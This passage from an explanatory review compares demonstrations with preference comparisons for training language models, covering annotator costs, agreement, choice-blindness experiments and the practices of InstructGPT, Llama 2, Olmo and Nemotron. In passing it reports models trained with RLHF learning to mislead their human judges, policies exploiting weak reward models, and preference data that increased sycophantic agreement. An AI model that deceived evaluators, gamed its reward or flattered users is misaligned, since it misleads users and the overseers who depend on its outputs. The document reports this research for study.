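That last change also narrows the gap between the responses, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, but widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

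They support this with a formula for the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data, if chosen and rejected responses were drawn independently:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x))^(1/β) · π_SFT(y | x)

π_chosen and π_rejected are the probabilities of an answer appearing as a chosen or rejected response, and β is the penalty strength, as before. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the SFT model, the trained policy exactly matches the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

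But they also note that developers usually set β between 0.03 and 0.1, where the formula predicts that the policy will strongly exaggerate the features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of chosen responses, 50% of rejected ones and 50% of the SFT model's answers. With β at 1, the policy would use it 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, and the policy would use it 98% of the time. This exaggeration can make a model's answers better than those in its data, but it can also fill them with headings.

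Geng and colleagues' results are also evidence against a strict limit. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but the 8B model trained on its answers scored 36.1, close to Pan and colleagues' best score. The two teams used different prompts, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

The findings conflict less than the conclusions. Even Pan and colleagues' poor chosen responses doubled the AlpacaEval score, and Geng and colleagues also found that much weaker chosen responses helped less. They disagree about whether quality still matters once the chosen response is about as good as the model's own answers. The measure may explain part of this disagreement, because a reward model picked Pan and colleagues' best answers and a language model judged the results, and both may have favoured the same style. On school mathematics, better chosen responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points.

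Researchers also disagree about how much the rejected response matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of pairing answers sampled for the same prompt and found that the choice of rejected response was critical. The best choice had a reward about two standard deviations below the average.

In another test, Pan and colleagues used their best answers as demonstrations and, separately, as the chosen responses in DPO, with the model's own current answers as the rejected ones. The model trained on demonstrations scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and 79.5 on school mathematics, and the DPO model scored 37.6 and 79.7. How a developer uses an answer can therefore matter very little when the answer is good, although it matters a great deal when the answer is weak.

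### Dividing a budget between the two

A company usually has to pay for both demonstrations and pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran over 1,000 fine-tuning experiments to see how to split the money. They used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and tested summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. The demonstrations and the pairs had different prompts, so the study compares two datasets a company might buy rather than two uses of the same answers.

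Spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best when it covered fewer than 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, spending most of the money on pairs was usually better. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Dropping demonstrations altogether hurt results, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often gave a bare answer, and DPO alone didn't teach it the required step-by-step format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results on school mathematics by 15–20%. A few demonstrations can teach the model a way of answering that it rarely produces on its own, and they do this much more efficiently than pairs.

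The best split between demonstrations and comparisons depends on their prices. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. At $1.00 and $0.67, a company with $10,000 could buy about 3,300 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, close to the one-to-three split that often worked best. Medical or legal answers would cost far more to write. The researchers simulated demonstrations costing up to ten times as much as comparisons, and buying some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons still worked best.

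### From policies to reward models

There is less evidence on separate reward models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper, tested how well models could tell better answers from worse ones after learning either from comparisons or by imitating good examples. Models trained on comparisons did much better, and often gained more from size, when the data ranked answers by degrees of quality, but the two methods did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong. Comparisons therefore seem most useful when quality comes in degrees, as it does in most writing.

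In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the full process directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chosen responses from 49,516 preference pairs, and used pairs from the same dataset to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on plain LLaMA didn't significantly improve its scores from a second, held-out reward model, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses was a competitive alternative. Reinforcement learning produced its best scores when LLaMA had first learned from 12,379 separate demonstrations.

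When GPT-4 judged the answers, however, the models trained with reinforcement learning did relatively worse, and the model that imitated the chosen responses stayed competitive. While Mukobi and colleagues were searching for good settings, 37% of their reinforcement learning runs became unstable. Their results reflect how hard the method was to run in 2023 more than the value of the labels.

Neither study tested whether a reward model can learn from answers weaker than those it will later score. It probably can, since it learns from the same differences that DPO uses. But a stronger policy's answers may differ from each other in ways that never appeared in the training pairs. The reward model might correctly score an answer with one invented fact above an answer with five, but be unable to choose the better of two accurate explanations.

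A researcher could train a reward model on Geng and colleagues' pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, have it rank several answers from the 8B model, and check the rankings against expert judgements.

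## Studies of annotators writing and comparing

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons: "It is far easier to judge than to generate." This could mean that people judge faster than they write, that they make fewer mistakes when judging, or that they can recognise a better answer than they could write. Some evidence supports each reading, but each has limits.

### How long writing and comparing take

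Several teams have timed annotators both writing and comparing. Annotators for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) wrote and compared short summaries of Reddit posts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), annotators wrote and compared summaries of passages from novels. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), contractors researched and wrote their own answers to questions, and compared pairs of answers from a model that searches the web. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations produced and compared real pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets.

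| Task | Writing one answer | Making one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a Reddit post | 3.3 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Summary of a passage from a novel, including reading | 6.5 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| The same, with three comparisons per reading | 6.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Answer researched on the web | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Piece of professional work | 7 hours | over 1 hour |

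Comparing was quicker in every case, though only by a third for the web answers. The figures for professional work are rough, because the seven-hour figure is an estimate for all 1,320 tasks and the one-hour figure comes from a subset of 220.

Reading time explains much of the variation. Wu and colleagues estimated that annotators took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Comparing was more than three times as fast as writing only when annotators made three comparisons per reading. Annotators took over 12 hours to read a whole book and just over an hour to summarise it, so someone who had to read the book first would save little more than an hour out of thirteen by comparing summaries instead of writing one.

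Annotators also need time to form an opinion. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), comparing two long answers about a document took annotators 419 seconds on average. The average rose only to 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. Explaining a judgment in full takes much longer. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute to judge an item and about five more minutes to talk through their reasoning.

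Low prices for comparisons apply only to short, simple material. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives 10 seconds to 5 minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Comparisons for WebGPT took ten minutes each, so an annotator paid $0.70 for each one would earn $4.20 an hour.

A comparison also contains much less information than a demonstration. Wu and colleagues estimate that a comparison provides less than one bit, while a written summary potentially provides thousands. Still, a model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and a model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The same annotators produced both kinds of label, so this is good evidence that comparisons can be worth annotators' time once a model has learned the basics from demonstrations.

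### Whether people judge more accurately than they answer

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy directly by giving 32 graduates, most of them experienced annotators, multiple-choice questions from five kinds of Chinese exam. Participants worked out some answers alone. For other questions, they read and judged two other people's worked answers before giving a final answer.

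In this experiment, judging improved accuracy on all five exams, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% in mathematics and from 49.1% to 58.1% in college English. The average time per question hardly changed, falling from 16.8 minutes to 15.4.

Part of the gain came from judges being able to build on two earlier attempts. Wen and colleagues accounted for this by comparing the judges with a majority vote among five people who had answered alone. The judges did about as well as the vote, although each judgement drew on the work of only three people. But the judges could reject both worked answers and give a third. In an ordinary preference comparison, an annotator who sees that both answers are wrong can only pick one or mark a tie.

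WebGPT offers evidence that people can recognise better answers than they write. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 demonstrations, then trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 answers. People preferred the picked answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, so the comparisons helped considerably. These figures measure the judges' preferences, and the judges could be wrong about which answer was better.

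### When judging is hard too

Wen and colleagues also tested participants on questions that a model answered better than most of them did. On an exam for English majors, participants got 34.4% right on their own and 67.2% after reading two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, whose answers were right 65.6% of the time. On difficult mathematics, participants rose from 43.8% to 68.8%, while the model scored 63.3%. Most of their gain probably came from adopting the model's answers. To improve a model, a developer needs judges who add something to its answers, and these participants scored 5.5 points above the model in mathematics and 1.6 in English.

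The participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy. Working alone, they rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 5 in English, where they got a third of the questions right, and at 2.2 in mathematics, where they did better. A company that used such ratings to find doubtful labels would have checked the mathematics answers first, although a larger share of the English answers were wrong.

Factual claims raise a similar difficulty. Nakano and colleagues thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective for their annotators, so they asked only whether each claim was common knowledge or had a reliable source. This makes judging easier, but a false claim with a respectable source passes. A model trained on such labels may learn to persuade people who check references. Wu, who ran the label-flipping experiments on HH-RLHF, cites research in which models trained with RLHF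 learned to mislead their human judges.

Comparisons are also less reliable when the source material is confusing. In the book project, annotators often had to judge a summary of earlier summaries, and they agreed less when those were incoherent.

### How often annotators agree

Most comparisons have no known correct choice, so researchers usually report how often two people choose the same response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured this in detail for short summaries of Reddit posts, and later projects followed its example.

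| Answers compared | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, varied requests | Training annotators with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, varied requests | Held-out annotators with one another | 77.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Annotators with one another | 72% |
| Web answers | Annotators with one another | 73% |
| Professional work | Experts with one another | 71% |
| Summaries of whole books | Two readers of each book | Nearly 80% |
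| Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues (2022) | Annotators with researchers | About 63% |

The last figure comes from Wu, who cites Anthropic's paper. InstructGPT's held-out annotators supplied none of its training data and took no screening test. They still agreed with one another more often than the annotators who had passed the test, so careful selection evidently doesn't guarantee higher agreement.

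Papers on some newer datasets report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47, equivalent to about 74% agreement if each answer won half the time. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several annotators per pair. These two values also reflect how strongly annotators preferred an answer, so they don't convert into a simple percentage.

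An agreement rate depends on the pairs as much as on the people. If a share P of annotators would prefer one answer, two annotators chosen at random agree at the rate

P² + (1 − P)²

If each annotator independently prefers one answer with probability P, two annotators will agree 50% of the time when P is 50%, 68% when P is 80% and about 90% when P is 95%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P depends on the reward gap between the answers, so the same annotators will agree less when the answers are closer in quality.

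Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning, with a setting that made its output more varied. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and a person had written the other. A developer who improves a model and then collects pairs from it may therefore see agreement fall even though the annotators are working just as well. Because agreement depends on the pairs, two annotation companies' agreement rates are comparable only if both labelled the same ones.

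The formula can also convert agreement into an estimated error rate, if we assume every pair has a right answer and people err independently and equally often. Agreement of 73% implies that each person is wrong 16% of the time, and 63% implies about 25%. Wu takes the 63% to imply 10–15% noise in HH-RLHF, which seems too low under these assumptions. But if some pairs have no right answer, neither estimate means much.

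### Fifty annotators and 200 swapped answers

Companies often ask annotators to justify their choices in writing, partly to check that they read the answers. Wu tested the value of these justifications using choice blindness, a method psychologists first used with photographs of faces. In that first experiment, when experimenters swapped the face a participant had chosen for the one they had rejected, participants noticed only 13% of the time.

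Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short replies from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed participants one reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the reply the participant had rejected.

Participants reported the swap on only 18 of the 200 trials (9%). When they didn't report it, their justifications were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. In one such trial, a participant chose a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

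Wu sorted all 200 justifications by which reply they described:

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that the wrong reply was on the page | 18 | 9% |
| Described the reply the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected reply now on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that a label records what the annotator preferred. Vague praise is especially weak evidence because it fits any reply. But the 69 justifications in the second row contain details that don't fit the reply on the page. A reviewer who checked each justification against both replies could have found up to 87 of the 200 swaps, including the 18 that participants reported. Companies that use justifications as a check should ask for specific details and compare them with the replies.

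The 91% isn't an error rate for preference labels, because participants made their choices before the swap and an ordinary annotation system would already have saved them. Wu didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the experiment doesn't show how stable the original choices were. The participants matched HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably hard to decide, which makes a swap easier to miss.

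The page also showed only one reply, without a label, whereas professional systems often keep both replies on the screen. Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine of them described it afterwards even though they had not reported any swaps.

The 200 trials came from only 50 participants, who each had four swaps. Thirty-nine of them reported none of their swaps, so all 18 reports came from the other 11. Wu's 95% interval, from 86% to 94%, appears to treat the trials as independent, so it is probably too narrow. Language models also did most of the sorting, although Wu checked it by hand. The study is good evidence that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for trained annotators.

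It also tested only reasons that people gave after choosing. By contrast, when WebGPT's annotators followed the full procedure, they gave an overall preference only after marking how well the sources supported each claim and then rating the answers on separate criteria. Testing whether this order produces more stable choices would require a separate experiment.

### Error or difference of opinion

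Researchers disagree about what a company should do when its annotators disagree. Some think annotators disagree mostly because they missed something or because nobody wrote down the priorities, so better instructions and training should help. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. Nakano and colleagues gave their contractors an order of priority, with unsupported claims at the top and irrelevant material near the bottom.

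Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where everyone's preference was slight. They classified a sample of these disagreements by cause and often found more than one cause for the same pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
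| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, though neither group had made a mistake. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited, and both were reasonable readings of the request.

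The problem for training is that a standard reward model gives no warning of such splits. Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted reward gaps for divisive pairs similar to those for pairs people agreed on, even when they trained it on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Their alternative, a distributional reward model, predicts both an average score for each answer and how much people's scores vary. The difference between two answers' scores then has a spread of

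√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the two scores and ρ measures how far they move together. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie. Suppose that answer A's average score is 1 point higher than B's. If the spread of the difference is 0.5, 84% of people prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If the spread is 2, 60% prefer A and 23% prefer B. A single score per answer can't separate these two cases.

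The distributional model chose the majority's answer about as often as a standard model did, and it was somewhat better at identifying divisive pairs. Given one divisive MultiPref pair and one that annotators agreed on, it identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time. The standard models did so 44–46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Disagreement therefore contains usable information, but the method doesn't yet detect divisive pairs accurately.

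People who favour consistency can reply that an assistant has to give some answer about the necklace and that the developer may decide how long it should be, so annotators who ignore that decision are making errors, whatever their own taste. Those who take this view can also argue that Zhang and colleagues' figures understate mistakes, because two annotators who both overlook an error will agree. Classifying the disagreements also involved judgement. Three of the researchers independently sorted the same 50 disagreements from each dataset, and their kappa was only about 0.6.

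Those who want to keep disagreement can answer that a rule about length makes the labels consistent but doesn't make users want the same thing. Agreement after discussion may also mean that one colleague gave way. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a company trying to maximise agreement may get comparisons that teach a model only superficial things. Stiennon and colleagues' own results offer some support, since leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't improve their reward models.

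A company can set a fixed policy and still record annotators' disagreement. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy under which a model refuses a request if any annotator thinks it should, and following it requires keeping the minority's labels. The company would also have to be careful with automatic evaluation. Of the 50 prompts that Zhang and colleagues' model rated most divisive in a public test, 21 divided people over whether to comply or refuse, and the test's automatic judge always preferred the answer that complied.

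Collecting more labels per pair doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they prefer different answers. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If labelers and researchers each erred independently 17% of the time, agreement would be 72% for single labels and about 78% for majorities. The result would be the same if nobody erred but 83% of people truly preferred one answer and 17% the other.

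Having the same annotator label a pair again would be more informative. Annotators who make random mistakes contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, while annotators with different tastes repeat their own choices. If annotators matched their own earlier labels 95% of the time but one another's only 72% of the time, random mistakes couldn't explain the gap. Someone would still have to read some of the pairs that annotators keep disagreeing on, because an annotator who never opens the source document will also repeat the same choice.

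## What training reports show annotators were asked to do

A developer that buys labels has to turn the two standards into screening tests, written instructions and checks. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Meta's paper on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, explain how each company did this with human annotators. Reports from 2025 and 2026 instead describe models writing most of the demonstrations and making many of the comparisons.

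### Forty contractors for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In the screening test, candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7, with a pass mark of about 6. Candidates also ranked model answers and flagged sensitive text. For these tasks, the pass mark was about 75% agreement with the researchers' own choices.

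Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts, and they had also written nearly 90% of those prompts. They did less separate writing than the count suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens (a sentence or two) for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Answers of that length are much easier to write than a legal memo or a working program.

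The researchers trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Its loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes raised its reward-model scores and human ratings. They therefore used the reward model to choose the final SFT model, so the comparisons used to train the reward model also helped determine how long to train on the demonstrations.

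### One ranking, up to 36 pairs

The rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts, 80% of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor rated between four and nine answers one at a time and then put them in order. A ranking of K answers settles the order of

K(K − 1)/2

pairs, because each answer meets K − 1 others and this count includes every pair twice. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the whole set held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers removed ties.

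The pairs taken from one ranking share much of their information. Nine answers form 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could give. The pairs also share mistakes, so a contractor who accidentally ranks the best of nine answers last gets all eight pairs that include it wrong.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each answer could appear in up to eight separate training updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses, which greatly improved the model's accuracy on new comparisons. The model then scored each answer only once, and a prompt with nine answers counted no more than a prompt with four.

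The researchers also encouraged the contractors to mark a tie when answers seemed about equally good, and dropped the tied pairs before training. This kept many near-random choices out of the data, but it also meant the reward model got no direct training on which answers were equally good.

To test whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular people, the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out. Most of what they learned therefore carried over to other people, although all the contractors had passed the same test and received the same training.

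### Instructions for when criteria conflict

According to Lambert, OpenAI's published instructions for annotators are still a popular example of such guidance. In them, OpenAI asks annotators to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and is most specific about what to do when these aims conflict. Annotators should usually rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy, legal advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they should consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

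A second set of instructions covers a narrower task, in which a model must continue a possibly offensive sentence respectfully. Annotators rate how toxic each continuation is and how naturally it follows, then rank the continuations. If two are plausible but one is slightly more plausible and slightly more toxic, annotators should rank the less toxic one higher.

Both sets of published instructions were for evaluating models. When the same contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Someone who followed the published instructions would therefore have mislabelled some training pairs, such as those where a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left to later work.

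They also revised the instructions during the project as they found confusing passages and changed their minds about what to measure. Labels from different months may therefore follow slightly different standards. A developer combining them needs a record of which version of the instructions each annotator used.

### Demonstrations for Llama 2

A year later, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that Meta had set aside millions of third-party demonstrations because they lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. It instead used a much smaller set from annotators hired through vendors, and stopped collecting them at 27,540. The paper reports that results improved notably but gives no figures.

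Candidates had to pass four tests, whose requirements included matching the researchers on at least 27 of 31 questions about grading and ranking answers, and writing at least six answers that scored above 4 on average for readiness to use. Those who passed were told to write informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless answers, and to put harmlessness first when a prompt was risky. OpenAI had given its contractors the opposite priority for training data, so the two companies' ideal answers to the same risky prompt could differ.

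Reviewers then read the demonstrations, approved good ones, corrected small faults themselves, and returned the rest with feedback. Their checklist covered whether an answer fitted the earlier conversation, followed the prompt, contained no language errors and avoided banned content. It didn't cover factual accuracy, even though the writers were instructed to answer truthfully, so a well-written but false answer could be approved.

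Meta stopped buying demonstrations partly because Touvron and colleagues checked 180 human answers against the SFT model's and found that the model's were often just as good. They then put more of their annotation effort into preference comparisons. The check covered less than 1% of the demonstrations, and they don't report how often the model matched or beat the annotators. They also found large differences between vendors, so another vendor's annotators might have kept producing better answers than the model for longer. Still, the check suggests that it is sensible to buy demonstrations only while annotators write better answers than the model does.

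### Over a million comparisons

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one. Touvron and colleagues preferred pairs to longer rankings because pairs let them cover a wider range of prompts for the same effort.

Annotators couldn't declare a tie, but they graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". On new comparisons about helpfulness, the reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices with the strongest grade and 54.7% of those with the weakest. The weakest grade seems to have worked much like a tie, since the reward model predicted those choices only slightly better than chance.

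Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, so they did not have to weigh one against the other in each comparison. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful to the person who asked but are unsafe. Meta also trained a separate reward model for each quality. The safety model predicted 64.5% of annotators' choices about safety but only 56.2% of their choices about helpfulness.

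Meta's safety data show how the standards for comparisons and demonstrations differ. After Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the chosen answer was safe in 18%. More than a third of the chosen answers therefore violated Meta's own guidelines, which ruled them out as demonstrations, but Meta could still use them in comparisons.

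Touvron and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model to copy its worst annotators along with its best, and that the skill of the best writers limits how good the model can become. But annotators can judge answers they couldn't have written, just as people who can't paint can appreciate and criticise art. The researchers credit RLHF with enabling language models to write better than annotators on some tasks, and suggest that "supervised data may no longer be the gold standard."

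That is an interpretation of one project, which didn't test spending the same budget on each kind of label. It also needs qualifying because models can outdo demonstrators whose errors are scattered, and plausible but false answers can mislead judges.

### Turning comparisons into demonstrations

Meta used its comparisons to produce new demonstrations through a method called rejection sampling. The model generates K answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer as though an annotator had written it. Meta used only this method in its first few rounds of RLHF and later followed it with reinforcement learning. It sampled answers only from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of those answers.

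Sampling more answers raises the best score, but with diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. These are gains in the reward model's score, so the real improvement will be smaller wherever the reward model is wrong.

Both halves of the rule apply in rejection sampling. The reward model only has to find the best of K answers, but that answer then becomes a demonstration and has to be good in its own right. Answer A, for example, could win despite its wrong deadline. A developer can catch such errors by checking the winner against the email and discarding the prompt if no answer passes.

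When Meta trained its third version only on samples from the second, the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but they again give no figures.

### Why comparisons go stale

Answer A is still a better summary than B, but once a model stops getting names and train arrangements wrong, it no longer writes answers like B. The reward model now has to compare two accurate summaries that differ in emphasis or tone, and training on the old pairs does little to prepare it for this. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it pushes the policy towards answers the reward model overrates, which annotators can catch only if they are shown them.

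Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes in this way. They collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. Lambert calls this a need for on-policy data, meaning answers from the model being trained or a closely related one.

This problem mostly doesn't affect demonstrations. Developers usually train a pretrained model on them, and the SFT loss doesn't depend on which mistakes the current model makes, so a good summary remains a good target. But demonstrations can become outdated when facts change, and a better model may have nothing left to learn from them. *Olmo 3* reports that training its SFT model further to imitate reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made it worse, but that the same traces were of some use when paired with much worse answers.

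Old comparisons can still be useful. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its training mix, saw no harm from them, and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on two public sets of human comparisons, HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena, together with synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same mixture for a later model. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the Allen Institute reused Olmo 3's non-reasoning demonstrations and preference pairs unchanged for a model with a different architecture. Little was lost by doing so, because many of Olmo 3's pairs had already come from other companies' models. None of these projects compared the old pairs with fresh ones, so they show that developers find old comparisons acceptable, but not that reusing them loses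 nothing.

### Six weeks of comparisons

Comparisons are awkward to buy because they go stale. Lambert describes a typical small contract, which costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. They spend the first weeks on calibration, finding and correcting annotators' misreadings of the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than of the later data. If the batches are equal in size and the buyer discards the first two, each remaining comparison costs 50% more than it would if the buyer kept them all.

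By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the data improve its model. The buyer needs working training code and evaluations before the first batch arrives, because it can't tell the vendor what to change until it has trained on the data. A team without them may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Postponing the contract is also hard because vendors book mathematics and programming annotators weeks ahead. Lambert thinks companies have probably wasted millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model. He adds that buying written demonstrations involves less time pressure.

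The contract must also specify who writes the prompts. Lambert mentions a concern, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, that people who write a prompt may favour answers that agree with them. Meta's annotators both wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Giving these jobs to different people would avoid this bias, but it makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to choose an answer before the next message can be written.

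### Who writes and compares now

Olmo 3's developers used about 2.3 million demonstrations to train its reasoning model. Many of the prompts came from people, including users of public chatbots, but other models wrote the answers. For programming problems, the developers generated up to 16 answers per prompt and filtered them with test cases written by GPT-4.1. For requests with precise constraints, they kept only answers that a program had verified. They also removed answers with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other AI developers. Meta had its reviewers do this kind of filtering.

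Training on correct answers can still have side effects that no reviewer would notice. The same developers tested datasets by adding each one to a small base mixture. Adding demonstrations of precise instruction following raised a model's score on IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered its score on a programming test from 35.4 to 25.0. Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as check each answer.

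*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA uses rejection sampling to make demonstrations of conversation. GLM-5, a Chinese open model, writes several answers, and a reward model picks the best. Some conversations include weaker answers in earlier turns so that the model being trained learns to recover from a poor start. NVIDIA computes the loss only on the final answer in these conversations, so only that answer has to be ideal.

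NVIDIA also filters out some records of a model's actions that end in a correct software fix. These records include habits that NVIDIA doesn't want to teach, such as editing without running tests or leaving debugging code behind.

Models now make many of the comparisons too. Olmo 3's preference data consisted of 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Training on these pairs more than doubled the rate at which the 7B model sycophantically agreed with users. Training on only the pairs labelled by size led to more sycophantic agreement than training on only the pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Comparisons can therefore still teach an unwanted preference when models replace human annotators.

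People still supply some of the comparisons used to train automatic judges. NVIDIA's recent generative reward models are language models that reason about two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on human choices from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it built a larger reward model because stronger policies had become better at exploiting weak reward models. Developers can give this larger model written principles and change them without retraining it. Some of the instructions annotators once received now go to the reward model. NVIDIA still runs several rounds of RLHF, looking for weaknesses after each one and preparing data to address them.

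*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that needs both rankings and reference answers that are very like demonstrations. Annotators rank three answers from the same model, and the reward model learns that the second-best answer is closer to the best than the worst is. During reinforcement learning, it scores each new answer by how closely it resembles a reference answer from a person or a strong model. The reference has to be good in absolute terms because the policy learns to resemble it.

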